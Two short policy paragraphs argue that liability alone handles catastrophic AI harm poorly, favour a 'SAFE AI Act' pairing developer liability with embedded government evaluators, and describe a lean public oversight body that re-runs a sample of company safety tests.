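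Liability takes effect after the harm is done. It works well when a company can pay for the damage, but a company that caused a catastrophe might go bankrupt long before compensating everyone. The victims would also have to prove which model was responsible, using evidence that the company controls. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions and also put government evaluators inside the companies, which seems better than either measure alone.

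A public oversight body shouldn't try to match AI companies' research. It can let the companies run most of the tests, repeat a sample of them, and concentrate on the dangers the companies have least reason to report. This would take far fewer people than testing everything, but they would have to be skilled enough to notice what a report left out, and they would need regular practice on the newest models to maintain that skill.
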